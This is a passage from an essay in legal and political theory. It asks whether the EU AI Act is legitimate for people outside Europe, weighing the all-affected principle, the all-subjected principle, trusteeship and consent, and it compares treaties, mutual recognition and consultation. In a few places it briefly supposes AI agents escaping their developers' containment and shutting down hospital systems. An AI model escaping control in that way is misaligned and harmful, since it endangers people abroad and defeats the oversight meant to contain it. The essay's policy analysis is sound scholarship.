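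Much of what the law requires in practice took shape after the 2024 vote, when independent experts drafted the code of practice. The Commission now interprets the testing exemption and decides whether to open a case. Parliament elects the Commission's president and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority, but it can't order an investigation of OpenAI. It also can't repeal the Act alone, since normally only the Commission can propose a law.

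Scholars have long disagreed about how much this distance from voters matters, and *The EU global regulatory state and the search for transnational democracy* (Weimer, 2025) sets out several of their positions. Giandomenico Majone thinks EU regulation is valuable because it is efficient and keeps short-term politics out. Jürgen Habermas replies that officials need the support of a European democratic public to resist concentrated economic interests. The drafting of the code fits Habermas's worry better, since a few companies with a lot at stake got much of what they asked for.

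Christian Joerges defends the EU on different grounds, arguing that it can correct the democratic failings of nation states. The Portuguese, for example, have no vote in France but do have a say in the EU law that binds a French AI developer. This is a good argument for common rules within Europe. But Kenyans share no parliament with France or California, so they have no such say over a developer in either place.

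In a Eurobarometer survey for the Commission, published in February 2025, 84% of respondents agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This suggests broad support for regulating AI. But the question was about workplaces, and it is easy to agree to careful management when no drawbacks are mentioned. The survey result doesn't show whether Europeans would wait six months longer for a new model so that its developer could test it properly.

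### A say for everyone affected

If Europeans gave only loose consent and everyone else gave none, the Act's legitimacy has to rest on something else. The all-affected principle is the most demanding candidate. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". They introduce it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, helping some countries and harming others. The American authorities do nothing, so foreign governments send spies and soldiers. Most governments, unlike the EU, have no peaceful way to influence an AI developer in Texas.

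The philosopher Robert Goodin gives the principle its most radical form in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argues that a vote can't go only to the people a decision actually affects, because who they are depends on what the voters decide. If a government forbids the release of a model, for example, the patients in Lisbon face no danger from it, but it would be absurd to deny them a say for that reason. He concludes that the vote must go to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since almost anything could come up for decision, nearly everyone in the world would get a vote on nearly everything.

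Goodin knows this isn't feasible, so as a second best he suggests that international law could make governments compensate the outsiders whose interests they affect. Compensation might suit the owner of a damaged server, but it does much less for a patient who died because the hospital's systems failed. It also gives nobody a chance to refuse the risk beforehand.

His later work is easier to apply. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin argues that it once made sense for neighbours to share a government, because they dealt with one another most often, most deeply, on the widest range of matters and with the greatest certainty. Now that distant people can affect one another just as much, location is a poor guide to who should vote. Outsiders could vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide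 powers between levels of government. On this view, Kenyans might vote on safety duties for frontier models but not on French school holidays.

Anyone who uses this principle to defend the AI Act must also accept that if Kenyans should have a vote on American AI law because it affects them, Americans should have one on the AI Act for the same reason.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't determine who belongs in which electorate, which was its original purpose. If everyone has a vote on everything, there are no boundaries between electorates. The essay also asks why votes should be equal if the right to vote depends on a person's interests. A nurse whose hospital depends on a vulnerable network has more at stake than someone who never uses a computer.

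Fung and Gray offer a way round both problems. They point out that a vote is only one form of influence. A government can also let outsiders speak, or require its officials to review how a decision affects them, and it can match the form of influence to what people have at stake. The principle could also serve more modestly as a "tripwire", triggered when a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it. The case of the person in Nairobi would certainly trigger it. The Commission would then know that something was missing, though not exactly what to do about it.

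### A say only for those the law binds

The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to the people a law binds. A similar principle gives one to anyone a state coerces, such as a migrant it stops at a border. Both principles almost reverse the two groups' positions. European law binds American developers, so Americans who work for them might have a claim to a say in Brussels. The person in Nairobi would have none, because neither the EU nor the United States binds or coerces her.

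That result is hard to accept. Goodin's example is a fishing quota that binds only a country's own fishermen but affects everyone who fishes the same stock. An AI agent that shuts down a hospital affects its victims far more than the quota affects foreign fishermen, and it also does so without ordering them to do anything.

Defenders of the narrower principle can reply that other people's decisions often affect us without giving us a right to vote on them. A café owner, for example, has no vote on whether a competitor opens across the street. A state that gives people orders is different because it claims the right to rule them.

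The reply works for cafés but not for serious physical danger, which most legal systems forbid people to impose on others merely for their own convenience. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the narrower principle sympathetically but conclude that it has serious difficulties and works best as part of the all-affected principle. The most plausible position lies between the two principles: people should have some say over a decision that exposes them to grave harm, whether or not it binds them, but not over everything that affects their interests.

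### States as trustees for outsiders

Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli professor of international law, asks less of governments. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he argues that each state holds its power partly in trust for everyone its policies affect. He gives three reasons: peoples can't control their own lives if others decide for them from abroad, every person has equal moral worth, and each state has exclusive use of part of an earth that belongs to everyone.

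A trustee state may still put its own citizens first, but it must consider foreigners' interests, let foreigners be heard, and accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some losses.

These duties fall on the United States as well as the EU. The United States would have to hear from the patients in Lisbon before letting a Californian developer run a dangerous test. The EU would have to hear from Kenyans, but the Act falls short of this. Benvenisti's minimum would seem to demand that the EU make developers who sell in Europe test for the mobile-money fraud described earlier, since this would hardly burden the EU, but Article 55 does not require such tests.

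One objection to Benvenisti's theory is that empires also claimed to be trustees for the peoples they conquered. He replies that his version restrains powerful states rather than licensing them to intervene, because it invites foreigners into their decisions. In a later essay, *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2015) adds that even human rights protection treats outsiders "as objects rather than as agents" when another state imposes it from abroad. This seems right, and it means that European officials can't use his theory to present the AI Act as a gift to Kenya. A rule that saved 38,750 lives abroad would still fail as trusteeship if nobody there had been able to comment on it.

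The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, finds that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. That support is useful, but the opinion was advisory and concerned greenhouse gases, and the court used the phrase in discussing fairness to future generations. It didn't decide what a government owes people abroad whom an AI model might harm.

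Ganesh (2017), in *Unilateral Jurisdiction to Provide Global Public Goods*, criticises Benvenisti on different grounds. He follows Immanuel Kant in thinking that law exists to keep people free from others' control, not to improve their well-being. In his view, a state must provide public goods for its own people and may regulate foreigners where that is necessary, even without proving that it has suffered harm. In return, it must answer legal challenges before an international tribunal and respect the human rights of the foreigners it regulates. Criddle starts from much the same idea of freedom but draws a far more restrictive conclusion.

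Ganesh's account suits the AI Act quite well, because the EU can then say openly that it is protecting Europeans. He also points out that small states use extraterritorial laws. In 2014 Singapore made companies liable for burning forests in Indonesia when this pollutes Singapore's air. An escaped AI agent is a similar danger because it does damage in a country other than the one where it started.

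But the Act doesn't meet his condition about a tribunal, since a developer can challenge the Commission only in the EU's own courts. Meeting it would also help OpenAI more than the person in Nairobi, whose complaint is usually that the EU did too little.

### When governments can't wait for consent

Safety from escaped agents is partly a public good. If a developer contains its agents properly, everyone is safer, including people whose governments did nothing to help. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. And if a rule needed every country's consent, any one country could block it.

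*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examines how governments deal with this problem in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. It finds that treaties still rest largely on consent, but that governments increasingly go around them, acting alone or through informal groups dominated by a few powerful states. The AI Act fits this pattern, which helps explain why the EU acted alone but doesn't show that it was entitled to. Krisch worries that most states lose control when consent declines.

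Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, doubt that weaker states had much control to lose. Powerful states could usually get the agreement they wanted, so weaker ones often consented as a formality. Benvenisti and Downs quote the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compares this to clicking "I Agree" on Microsoft's terms because being left out would be worse. Once powerful states stop asking for consent, they can no longer use it to justify what they do and have to give reasons instead.

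The shrimp dispute supports them up to a point. The hearing that the four Asian countries won may have helped their exporters more than a formal right to refuse a treaty. But they won it from a tribunal that existed only because governments, including their own, had agreed to it. No such tribunal oversees the AI Act, so Krisch's doubt about how much these procedures compensate weaker states seems justified here, at least for now.

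Weimer takes a similar view of unilateral rules. She thinks the EU is probably right that they are sometimes the only way to protect important values while international cooperation is failing. But she argues that when the EU acts alone, it owes people abroad procedures that include them and draw on their knowledge of local conditions. Urgency would be a weak reason to exclude Kenyan experts from a test for fraud in Nairobi.

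### The realistic alternatives

The table compares what four alternatives, and the Act itself, would give people at risk who live outside the developer's country.

| Arrangement | Refuse | Set conditions | Be informed first | Withdraw later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside say | No | No | Only what the developer or its government publishes | No |
| The AI Act as it stands | Europeans can refuse the product | Europeans can; others benefit by chance | European officials | Europeans can exclude the model, but copies remain |
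| A treaty | A state can stay out, but remains at risk | Members bargain over them | Members, if the treaty requires it | A state can leave, but remains at risk |
| Mutual recognition | Each state still controls its own market | Mainly states with rules of their own | Only if regulators share reports | A state can stop recognising another's rules |
| Consultation of affected states | No | They can ask, and the EU must give reasons for refusing | Governments facing a particular danger | They can ask for a review |

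Leaving all regulation to the developer's own country would best protect Americans' control over American companies. But it would serve none of the four functions of consent for the patients in Lisbon, unless the US government chose to listen to them.

A treaty comes closest to consent, but a government that joins one consents to the treaty, not to the risk. If Kenya refused to join, it would avoid the treaty's obligations, but its hospitals would be just as exposed as before. Joining and later leaving would not reduce that exposure either. The right to leave is much more valuable to the country where the developer is based, because its departure can end the protection the treaty gives other countries.

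Governments could model an AI treaty on nuclear agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an international inspectorate and a non-proliferation treaty for AI, alongside national regulation and an American-led partnership with allies and companies. It notes that advanced AI may change societies so much that it requires democratic consent. A treaty between the EU, the United States, China and India would cover about 45% of the world's people, eight times as many as the EU alone. But Chinese citizens can't vote out the government that would sign for them, so even a treaty this broad could leave many of the people it covers without a say.

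Mutual recognition mainly helps people in countries whose developers must follow a foreign law. Kenya would gain little because it has no comparable rules for other countries to recognise.

Consultation offers less than a treaty but needs only the EU's agreement. The Commission could invite governments to name dangers specific to their countries, ask developers to test for the serious ones, and explain any refusals. It could also warn a government when an incident report described a danger to its people, leaving out details that would help attackers.

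The Commission could manage the work with a little over two more full-time staff if 100 governments each made one request a year and each request took five working days to assess. Governments don't always speak for the people most at risk, so the Commission should also accept requests from hospitals, banks and independent researchers.

Foreign governments still couldn't force the Commission to act, and a Commission under pressure from developers might refuse every request. If it had to publish its reasons, people could at least see that it was refusing, and a right to have a court review those reasons would make refusing harder. The Commission could probably start inviting requests under the current law, but the EU would probably have to amend the Act to give outsiders a right to an answer or to share companies' confidential reports.
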